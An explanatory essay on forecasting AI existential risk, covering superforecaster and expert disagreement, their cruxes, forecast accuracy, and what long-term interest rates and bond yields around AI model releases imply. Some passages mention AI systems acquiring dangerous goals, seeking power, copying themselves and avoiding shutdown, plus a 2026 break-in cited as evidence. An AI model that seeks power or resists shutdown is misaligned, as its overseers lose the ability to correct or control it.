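Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, as modified by their developers' training. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.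 He considers whether this could reflect some understanding of their own abilities, but shared training data could equally explain the agreement among newer models. Figures of 10% from the survey, a chatbot and Geoffrey Hinton therefore amount to much less evidence than three independent opinions would.

### Putting the two sides in a room

The 2022 tournament also tested whether participants could persuade each other, and they failed. The organisers spread the debate over 59 questions, too many for anyone to examine any of them thoroughly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, couldn't get sceptical colleagues to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he thought it was more than hype. Another participant, commenting on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, complained instead that most of the worried camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

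So the Institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time only on AI, with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned side had eleven specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

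The concerned group's median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25%, and the sceptics' started at 0.10%. The medians ended at 20% and 0.12%, and the debate contributed little to even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining 20-point gap.

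To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, meaning that the evidence is about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For a forecast of extinction, the July 2026 break-in has a ratio of at most 1.5, so the sceptic would need thirteen independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach 20%.

Disagreement about whether powerful AI will be developed explains almost none of the gap between the sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 someone will develop AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of one given its development is about 0.13% by the sceptics' forecasts and 23% by the concerned group's. The two groups disagree about what happens once powerful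 AI exists: how often such systems will acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society will respond, and how long AI will take to go from outperforming people at most work to far surpassing them at everything.

The definition of catastrophe made agreement harder. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept world output under $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone did not count, although many people who worry about AI consider it a catastrophe.

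#### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better cruxes were with a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her original 25%, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower her forecast now.

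One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. Concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. Even so, by the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5. The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, but it does not meet this test.

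Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group cared about how alignment research would go, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power and do harm. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups, which fits the argument that faster progress is nearly as likely if superintelligence goes well as if it goes badly.

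Surprisingly, the concerned experts and the sceptics each found it highly informative to ask whether members of their own group would change their minds over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of new information. That is sensible, but it means that the opinions of eleven concerned experts count as fewer than eleven independent opinions, and the same is true of the sceptics.

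#### A thousand years

Most of the disagreement disappeared when the Institute widened the question. The new version covered the next thousand years and counted any of several bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

The sceptics expect many of the same troubles as the concerned group, but expect them to develop more slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the animals that died out when humans arrived. Choosing a different reference class in this way can move a prior from a fraction of a percent to 17%, and eight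 weeks of discussion did not change either group's choice.

The two groups may agree less than they appear to. The Institute changed the deadline and the outcome at the same time, so nobody can tell which change closed the gap. People who have no idea what will happen in 2800 may also give middling numbers, which would make two such groups seem to agree.

The gap matters less for policy than for forecasting, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could support the same policy as someone who puts it at 25%. One of the sceptics stressed in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the group thought even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that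 more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Who has earned deference?

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes Carissa Véliz's view that the superforecasters are "probably closer" to the truth, though she thinks everyone is clueless. There is a good case for her preference. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that distinguished specialists were no better at reading emerging situations than attentive newspaper readers. A US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament in 2011, and for four years superforecasters without special expertise beat the experts, including analysts with access to classified data. Big Think suggests this is because specialists may become attached to a theory or gain attention from bold claims, while good generalists gather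 views from many sources and revise their own when the facts change.

Superforecasters are also less obviously biased about AI than AI experts are, since few of them have built a career on its dangers or its promise. And extinction is only partly a technical matter. To kill everyone, an AI would have to win some kind of struggle against governments and armies, and people who design neural networks have no special knowledge of how such struggles go.

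One objection to relying on superforecasters is that they earned their record on a different kind of question. In geopolitics, they can calculate base rates from many past elections, coups and border disputes, and most educated people already have a rough idea of how states behave. Forecasters of superintelligence have neither advantage. Expecting the world to stay much as it is wins tournaments about the next twelve months, but that habit would fail in this case if the technology were an exception.

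By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, as well as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall.

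The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that people could check, so differences in short-range skill can't explain why their estimates differed eightfold on the one question that nobody can check. Better short-range accuracy would have been the simplest reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, but it doesn't favour either figure.

On AI questions, experts have been slightly more accurate than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, though both groups thought it very unlikely. For the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was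 $65 million. GPT-4 alone is thought to have cost about $60 million.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert forecast is too low by a substantial margin. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's date of 2050 for AGI. However, AI does better on benchmarks than at real work, and the panel defines AGI in terms of real work, so the benchmark results don't establish that Metaculus's date of 2032 is right.

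These early results are also biased against sceptics. A forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong within three years, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be proved wrong until 2100. Sceptics will therefore make most of the forecasts that are proved wrong in the first decades, even if they are right about extinction.

The best argument for listening to specialists is that they know things generalists don't, such as which results are hype and which problems have resisted every attempt. On when AI will reach a given ability, they deserve more weight than superforecasters, even if their own record is poor. But on extinction it is hard to say what deferring to them would mean, because they disagree so widely. A quarter of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania points out that outsiders can usually trust an expert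 consensus, but that there isn't one here. Most of these researchers have also never worked on how an advanced system might go wrong, and those who have were more likely to be worried in the first place.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more telling than the exact percentage, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the survey's headline result, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace's more modest reading is better, because 5% was the median of answers that ranged from 0% to 100%.

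The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further and disregard all of these percentages. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability of AI extinction, unlike almost every other forecast a policymaker sees, doesn't come from a validated method. They object to forecasts on this one question, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's panel. Nothing in the record contradicts them. The Institute wrote after the 2022 tournament that it would take 10 to 20 years to begin to find out whether accuracy on short-range forecasts carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

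Forecasts of events much smaller than extinction can be checked sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters are slightly more worried than experts about disasters of this size, but about half as worried about the death of a tenth of humanity. They think AI is dangerous but doubt that accidents will grow into something from which the world can't recover.

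A reader can use the experts' risk estimates without accepting their view of how fast AI will improve. The Institute also asked for the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 under two assumptions about progress to 2030. The experts' median is 2% if progress is slow, with AI still a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two cases, someone who gives the rapid one a 20% chance arrives at an overall risk of 3.6%, while someone persuaded by the capability trends to give it 80% arrives at 8.4%. Critics have objected that the "slow" scenario already describes remarkable machines, so the 2% figure is not a forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

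The same figures give a rough check on a forecast of 11% for extinction. In 2022 the experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity. If that proportion still holds, their 10% for the rapid case implies about 2.5% for extinction. Moving from 2.5% to 11% requires a likelihood ratio of nearly 5, and July's break-in, which the panel hadn't seen, justifies a ratio of 1.5 at most. To stay at 11%, a forecaster therefore needs some further reason to think the panel is wrong, such as a belief that superintelligence is far more dangerous than AI that only matches the best humans. Without one, she should move towards 2.5%, but not all the way, because the panel has never had a forecast of this kind tested either.

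## What long-term interest rates should show if investors expected extinction or abundance

People who buy long-term bonds also forecast the distant future, and they lose money if they are wrong. Someone who lends to the US government for thirty years is betting, among other things, that she will be alive to collect the money and still have a use for it.

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect advanced AI to bring either extinction or abundance soon. If people expect humanity to die out, they have no reason to save. They also have little reason to save if they expect to be enormously rich, because money does them more good now, while they are comparatively poor. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so borrowers have to pay more interest. Chow and colleagues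 pointed out that long-term real rates were low.

The argument depends on how people save and on whether investors have thought about the question at all, but not on any view of how AI works or which past cases resemble it.

### Deriving the formula

Take a woman who can spend £100 today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. Four quantities determine how much interest she needs before she is willing to lend:

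| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ρ* | Impatience: how much less she values a benefit just because it comes a year later |
| *m* | The probability that humanity dies out during the year |
| *g* | The growth of her consumption over the year |
| *γ* | Her aversion to uneven consumption, which determines how quickly extra money loses value to her as she gets richer |

When her consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much to her if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

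Impatience reduces the value of next year's pound by a factor of 1 + *ρ*. She gets to spend it only if she survives, which has a probability of 1 − *m*. By then she will be richer, which reduces its value by a further factor of (1 + *g*)^*γ*. The interest has to make up for all of this:

1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*γ* / (1 − *m*)

When the quantities are small, this is very close to a simple sum:

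*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

If the market rate were lower, people like her would try to borrow and hardly anyone would lend, so the rate would rise until borrowing and lending balanced. Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the chance of extinction in *ρ*, but giving it a separate letter makes it easier to compare with a p(doom).

With impatience of 1% and *γ* of 1, the rule gives these rates:

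| What people expect | Sum | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no danger | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3% |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly chance of extinction | 1 + 3 + 2 | 6% |
| 30% growth for certain, no danger | 1 + 0 + 30 | 31% |

A 3% chance of extinction each year amounts to a 26% chance over ten years. Economic growth of 30% a year is a common benchmark for "explosive growth" caused by AI.

The effect is much smaller if people think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth next year, and growth is otherwise 2%. An extra pound is worth less to an investor when she is richer, so a pound next year is worth 1/1.02, or 0.98, of a pound today if growth is 2%, and 1/1.30, or 0.77, if it is 30%. The probability-weighted average is 0.959. Dividing 1.01 by 0.959 gives 1.053, so the interest rate is about 5.3%. Putting the average growth rate of 4.8%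 into the formula would have given 5.8%. The true rate is lower because money matters more to her if growth is only 2%, which gives that case more weight.

The predicted rate depends heavily on *γ*. Economists usually use values from about 0.5 to 5, so if investors were certain of 30% growth, the real rate would be anywhere from 16% to more than 150%. Even 16% is far above the real rates in Chow and colleagues' data, which never exceeded 5%.

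### Comparing the formula with actual rates

Many governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so the yield on such a bond is a real interest rate. According to Chow and colleagues, the US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. At that rate, a buyer who gives up £100 worth of goods gets back about £30 worth 50 years later. It's hard to see why anyone would accept this if they expected to be dead or far richer long before then.

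Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected transformative AI within ten years and gave it a low probability within thirty to fifty. The yields they used date from around the time of ChatGPT's release, but the Federal Reserve publishes yields on inflation-linked bonds for every trading day, so a forecaster can repeat the comparison with the latest ones. A yield of 2% or 3% would lead to much the same conclusion as 1.6%, but 7% would not.

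However, an effect of AI on rates is visible this way only if it is larger than the formula's errors. With 2% growth and no danger, the formula gives 3%, nearly twice the actual US rate at the end of 2022 and more than five points above the British one. It leaves out many things that affect rates, such as ageing populations, longer retirements and the demand for safe assets.

The size of the effect depends on the probability of extinction and on the length of the loan:

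| Chance of extinction before repayment | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 20.6 points | 7.4 points |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would therefore add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. The US 30-year rate moved by more than that during 2022. Even if every investor in the world agreed with Hubinger, it might not be possible to tell from the level of interest rates. A shared belief that extinction by the early 2030s was as likely as not would be much easier to detect.

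### Do growth expectations and interest rates move together?

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the growth half of the argument by measuring how real interest rates changed when professional forecasters surveyed in 89 countries changed their growth expectations for the next ten years. On average, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 points.

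They also compared long-term rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher rates tended to come before higher growth. If one takes this relationship "far too seriously", as they put it, the US ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

Earlier researchers often found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues think this was because those researchers estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation is changing fast. The 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive relationship, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a study of how bond yields change around the release of new AI models.

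The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the variation in how rates changed. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, although they report that keeping them doesn't reverse the results. Applying results from such small changes to a 28-point jump is an enormous extrapolation. If the relationship did hold, an effect of half a point per point of growth would still put the rate at about 16% if investors were certain of 30% growth. The lowest estimate, 0.2 points, would put it at 7%.

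The extinction prediction is harder to test because there is no data on interest rates before an extinction. The best evidence comes from people who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment became available in parts of Malawi, people who could now expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

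These results count against the objection that nobody changes their plans because they might die, though someone who expects only her own death may still save for her children. Nuclear war is the closest example of a shared threat. The 2023 forum post cites studies in which Americans who feared nuclear war saved less, but the paper describes the American studies as finding that they saved more. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the Cold War evidence doesn't clearly support either side.

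### Disasters that leave survivors

Someone who expected to survive a nuclear war would have reason to save more, because they might be poor afterward. If many people did this, they would bid up the price of safe bonds and push interest rates down.

A 3% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate in the example from 3% to 6%. A 3% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, but leaves them alive and governments able to repay their debts, lowers the rate from 3% to zero, because a pound is worth twice as much to people who have lost half of what they had. If investors thought both events equally likely, the two effects would cancel and the rate would stay at 3%, so investors could be quite worried even when the rate looks ordinary.

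This also means that interest rates can reflect only some kinds of doom. They depend on how likely lenders think it is that money will become worthless to them. Many people would call it an existential catastrophe if machines took permanent control, but if the machines kept people fed and honoured their savings, bondholders would have no reason to demand more interest. In the torn society with mass unemployment that Geoffrey Hinton describes, people who expected to lose their jobs would want to save more, which would tend to lower interest rates.

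Uncertainty about growth has a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the version of the formula that allows for it, the interest rate falls by half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 1 and AI raises the standard deviation of growth to 20 percentage points, the rate falls by two percentage points, which would cancel the effect of a rise in expected growth from 2% to 4%.

### Could abundance leave rates low?

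Several economists have argued that even a confident expectation of abundance need not raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) argues that an economy can grow by making more of the goods people already buy or by inventing new ones, such as antibiotics, which nobody could buy at any price in 1800. People who already own plenty of shoes have little reason to save for more, but they might save as much as they could for AI-developed treatments that added fifty healthy years to their lives, however rich they already were.

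The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can in principle keep the value of extra money high for ever, even as consumption grows without limit. Chow and colleagues accept this as an exception to their argument. Another exception arises if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. If everyone became ten times richer at once, nobody would feel any richer, so an extra pound would be worth as much as before.

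Both objections could be right, but past growth also brought new goods and envy between neighbours, and interest rates still tended to rise when people expected more growth. The objections therefore probably weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates without removing it, unless AI shifts growth much further towards new inventions. Neither objection applies to expected extinction, which would raise rates regardless of how many new goods people expected.

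#### Growth that passes most people by

The economist Caleb Maresca raises a deeper objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%. The simple formula would put the interest rate at 12%. In the model, though, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from its normal level of about 6% to more than 20%.

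The formula uses one growth rate for everybody, whereas Maresca's result comes from giving people different prospects. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. If the people whose saving determines the safe rate own few shares and their wages lose value, their consumption can fall while the economy booms. A worker who expects to consume 1% less each year wants to save in safe bonds, and for her the formula gives a rate of 1% − 1%, or zero.

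Chow and colleagues had replied to a simpler form of this objection in their post. They argued that prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if an elite became fabulously rich, its wish to borrow and spend early would determine the rate. They also thought that 30% growth across the whole economy couldn't happen without widespread benefits. The first reply has some force, because it isn't obvious why future billionaires wouldn't borrow from worried workers until the rate rose. But Maresca's model shows that a world in which they don't borrow enough for that is logically consistent. The second reply is weaker, since total output can grow at any speed while nearly all the gains go to the owners of the machines.

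Rates could also stay low if the people who gain most from AI save most of what they gain. In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI's gains go mainly to wealthy households, which consume a smaller share of their income than others, so total saving rises and interest rates fall. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would make it easier for the United States to repay its debts. Its bonds would then be safer, so lenders might accept a lower yield.

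Maresca has also modelled a force in the opposite direction. If households expect control of future AI labour to be divided according to wealth, they have a reason to compete for wealth. They accept a lower ordinary return on productive capital because owning it improves their position, so loans have to pay much more to attract them. One-year interest rates reach 10–16% in his main scenarios, compared with about 3% without this competition.

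Broadly similar beliefs about AI can therefore imply an interest rate near zero or one above 10%, depending on who gains from AI and why people want wealth. If any of these models is plausible, a low rate is much weaker evidence against abundance than the simple formula implies.

### Have investors thought about it?

According to Chow and colleagues, low rates can mean either that timelines are long or that investors are wrong. They consider the efficient market hypothesis a reasonable starting point and recommend treating interest rates as one model among several.

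Chow and colleagues add that anyone who believes the market is wrong has a chance to get rich. At a real rate of 1.6%, a bond that will pay £100 worth of today's goods in thirty years costs £62. At 5% it costs £23. An investor who thinks others will come to expect superintelligence can borrow such a bond, sell it for £62, buy it back for £23 when rates have risen, and keep the difference. She can profit once their expectations change, before superintelligence arrives. They estimate that investors could make $1 trillion or more from an error of this kind in US government bonds alone. If so, Chow and colleagues suggest, professional investors should already have made the trade and raised rates in the process.

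Critics answer that an investor may be unable to collect this profit. If other investors change their minds only when the transformation is under way, the profit will come when she is dead or so rich that it hardly matters. Until then her money is tied up and she can lose a lot of it. If the real rate fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, the bond's price would rise to £84 and she would lose more than £20.

An investor who expects extinction or abundance can also borrow money and spend it now. This benefits her even if nobody else ever agrees, because she has the holiday or the house whatever happens later. But a bank will lend her only so much, and one household's spending doesn't affect the world's interest rates. Tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move them. A few thousand people who had studied the question and were right could all spend as much as they liked without noticeably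 changing bond prices.

The same holds for a small group of well-informed investors. Suppose people who own 1% of the world's wealth are sure of 30% growth while everyone else expects 2%. If prices reflect a wealth-weighted average of expectations, which is Chow and colleagues' rough idea, the average is about 2.3%, and this raises the interest rate by 0.3 points.

When people argue about whether this would refute the efficient market hypothesis, some often take the hypothesis to mean that prices reflect everything that is known, while others take it to mean that nobody can reliably profit from the market's mistakes. A bond market in which hardly any trader had a view on superintelligence could be efficient in the second sense and still be useless as a forecast. A forecaster's inability to make money from a price therefore doesn't show that the price is informative.

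The case that investors were ignorant of AI was strong in 2022, when few bond traders had any reason to think about it. The case is weaker in late 2026, after senior researchers have warned of extinction on the evening news, and Andrews and Farboodi find that US government bond yields move around the release of major AI models. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, still discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Investors may have heard those expectations and disagreed with them, which would be informative. They may also have heard them and kept trading on inflation reports because that is what their employers pay them to do.

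A forecaster can express her doubts as a likelihood ratio. She might put the chance of rates this low at 60% if transformative AI were less than ten years away, because investors could be inattentive or expect unequal gains, and at 90% if it were further off. That ratio of 1.5 in favour of the longer wait would lower a 50% forecast of transformative AI within ten years to 40%. Someone with complete faith in markets and in the simple formula might say 5% instead of 60%, which would lower the same forecast to about 5%.

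### What a low rate rules out

When long-term real rates are around 2%, investors as a group are very unlikely to be confident of extinction within a decade, or of explosive growth that makes nearly everyone rich. Either belief should add at least several percentage points to the rate, and it would take a combination of the objections to explain why an effect that large is missing.

A low rate doesn't rule out much else. Investors could still give extinction a 10% chance over ten years, or a higher chance if they also feared disasters that some people would survive. They could be sure of a boom whose gains will go to a few people, or expect humans to lose control of the future but still receive their pensions. A low rate therefore shows that investors disagree with someone whose p(doom) is 90% by 2035, but not that they disagree with someone whose p(doom) is 10%.

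### Why a high rate could not tell extinction from abundance

Interest rates would show more about when investors expect a transformation than about what kind they expect. If the ten-year real rate were 2% and the twenty-year real rate were 5%, the implied rate for the second decade would be about 8%, which would suggest that investors expect something dramatic in that decade.

A rise in long-term interest rates would not show whether investors expected extinction or abundance, because either expectation could raise them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 30% growth every year for the next ten years. If that growth happened, a lender would end up about fourteen times richer, so the money she got back would be worth about a fourteenth as much to her as it is today. In this example, that chance raises the ten-year rate from 3% to about 4%. A 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade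 also raises it to about 4%, because being repaid when she is fourteen times richer is nearly as bad for the lender as not being repaid at all.

Comparing several bonds doesn't help either. Andrews and Farboodi point out that nobody would value a payment after an extinction, or in a world so rich that everyone has all they want. Two bonds that pay out on the same date would both be worthless in either case, so the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the worlds where money still matters.

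A high rate might not mean that investors expect either extinction or abundance. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that real rates will rise for a considerable time because a true AI boom would create extremely high demand for capital spending. Companies would spend this way if they merely expected data centres to be profitable. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that investment in data centres is already pushing rates up, but that lower investment in housing is offsetting this for now.

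For most forecasters, a five-point jump in long-term real rates would be a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but almost no reason to change how likely they think extinction is compared with abundance once it arrives. A forecaster convinced by the arguments about new goods and unequal gains might think that expecting extinction raises rates and expecting abundance doesn't. To read the jump as a sign of fear, she would still have to rule out the building boom and Maresca's race for wealth, both of which raise rates without anyone expecting to die.

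## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Interest rates depend on so much besides AI that a forecaster could detect AI's effect on their level only if it were very large. A change over a few weeks is easier to trace, because slow influences such as population ageing barely change in that time. If bond yields tend to move around the time AI companies release new models, the releases are a plausible cause.

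Economists call this approach an event study. They list the dates on which news arrived, measure how far a price moved around each one, and compare the average move with the average around randomly chosen dates. A single date is nearly useless because other news also moves prices. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and nobody can separate the two effects on that month's yields. Over many releases, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down and mostly cancel out.

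### Thirty release dates

In the July 2026 version of their study, the economists Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. These four companies appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and also from 30 before to 30 after. Both windows start before the release because news leaks. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

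The windows overlap a great deal, because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, five of them between 30 January and 27 February. To share out each day's movement among the releases, the study uses this equation:

change in yield on day *t* = sum of *α*(*j*) for every release whose window includes *t* + other news

*j* is the number of trading days since the release, so *α*(5) is the typical change five days after a release and *α*(−10) is the typical change ten days before one. If a day falls five days after one release and ten days before another, its expected change is the sum of the two. Adding up all the *α*s in the window gives the total effect of a typical release. This method is exact only if every release has the same effect and overlapping effects add up, and Andrews and Farboodi accept that it is an imperfect fix.

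They then tested whether the total could be luck. In this permutation test, a computer draws random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and recalculates the total, repeating this 5,000 times. If 100 of these random sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, that is 2%. They double this to 4% because an equally large rise would have been just as interesting. This is the p-value, the chance of seeing a movement at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

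A company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one, and a comparison with random dates doesn't account for this. The time-shift test does, because it keeps the real pattern of release dates and shifts the whole record of yields earlier or later by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out the eight most recent release dates, which makes it more likely to miss a real effect.

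Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi split the releases into two groups using the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier around the release in 17 cases (the "faster" group) and later in 13 (the "slower" group).

### Yields fell

Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

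Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve series, seven maturities of ordinary bonds and five of inflation-linked ones. With twelve independent tests, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold by luck. To correct for this, they compared the largest movement in any series with the largest movement in each random draw. These are the corrected p-values:

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
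|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all releases, only one of the four tests passes the 5% threshold, and its p-value rises to 0.078 when doubled to allow for having tried two windows. The evidence is much stronger for the "faster" group, where the doubled p-value is 0.014. The "slower" group shows no detectable movement.

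In the 15-day window, yields also tended to fall more when a release brought the Metaculus forecast date forward by more, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 for 10- to 20-year bonds. In the 30-day window, the correlation drops to about 0.2, which could easily be chance.

The falls in yields around "faster" releases don't depend on any one date, although dropping certain pairs or trios of dates makes them statistically insignificant. At long maturities, they remain significant after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They are also larger than one would expect around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions, which makes it less likely that such events caused the falls by coinciding with the releases.

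Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is harder to explain. Leaks of the release date could be the cause, but prices on a betting market about when GPT-5 would come out began to move only four days beforehand. Bond traders may instead have been reacting to hints about how good the model would be, which had circulated for months.

The second problem is that yields don't rise around "slower" releases, although they should if bad news had the opposite effect to good news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability still rose by an average of half a point around "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around "faster" ones. However, nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95% since then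 and has had little room to rise.

### Did investors become less afraid of extinction?

The fall in yields could mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction, or less hopeful of a world so rich that nobody needs money. Comparing an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked bond that pays out on the same date can show whether either change explains the whole fall.

Suppose investors cut the chance that money will be worthless by that date from 10% to 5%. Both bonds become 5.6% more valuable, so the ratio of their prices stays the same. In the data, the ratio barely moved for short maturities but rose for longer ones. The rise is marginally significant at nine years and becomes more significant at longer maturities. Something else must therefore have changed too, most likely expected inflation, because lower inflation makes only the ordinary bond more attractive.

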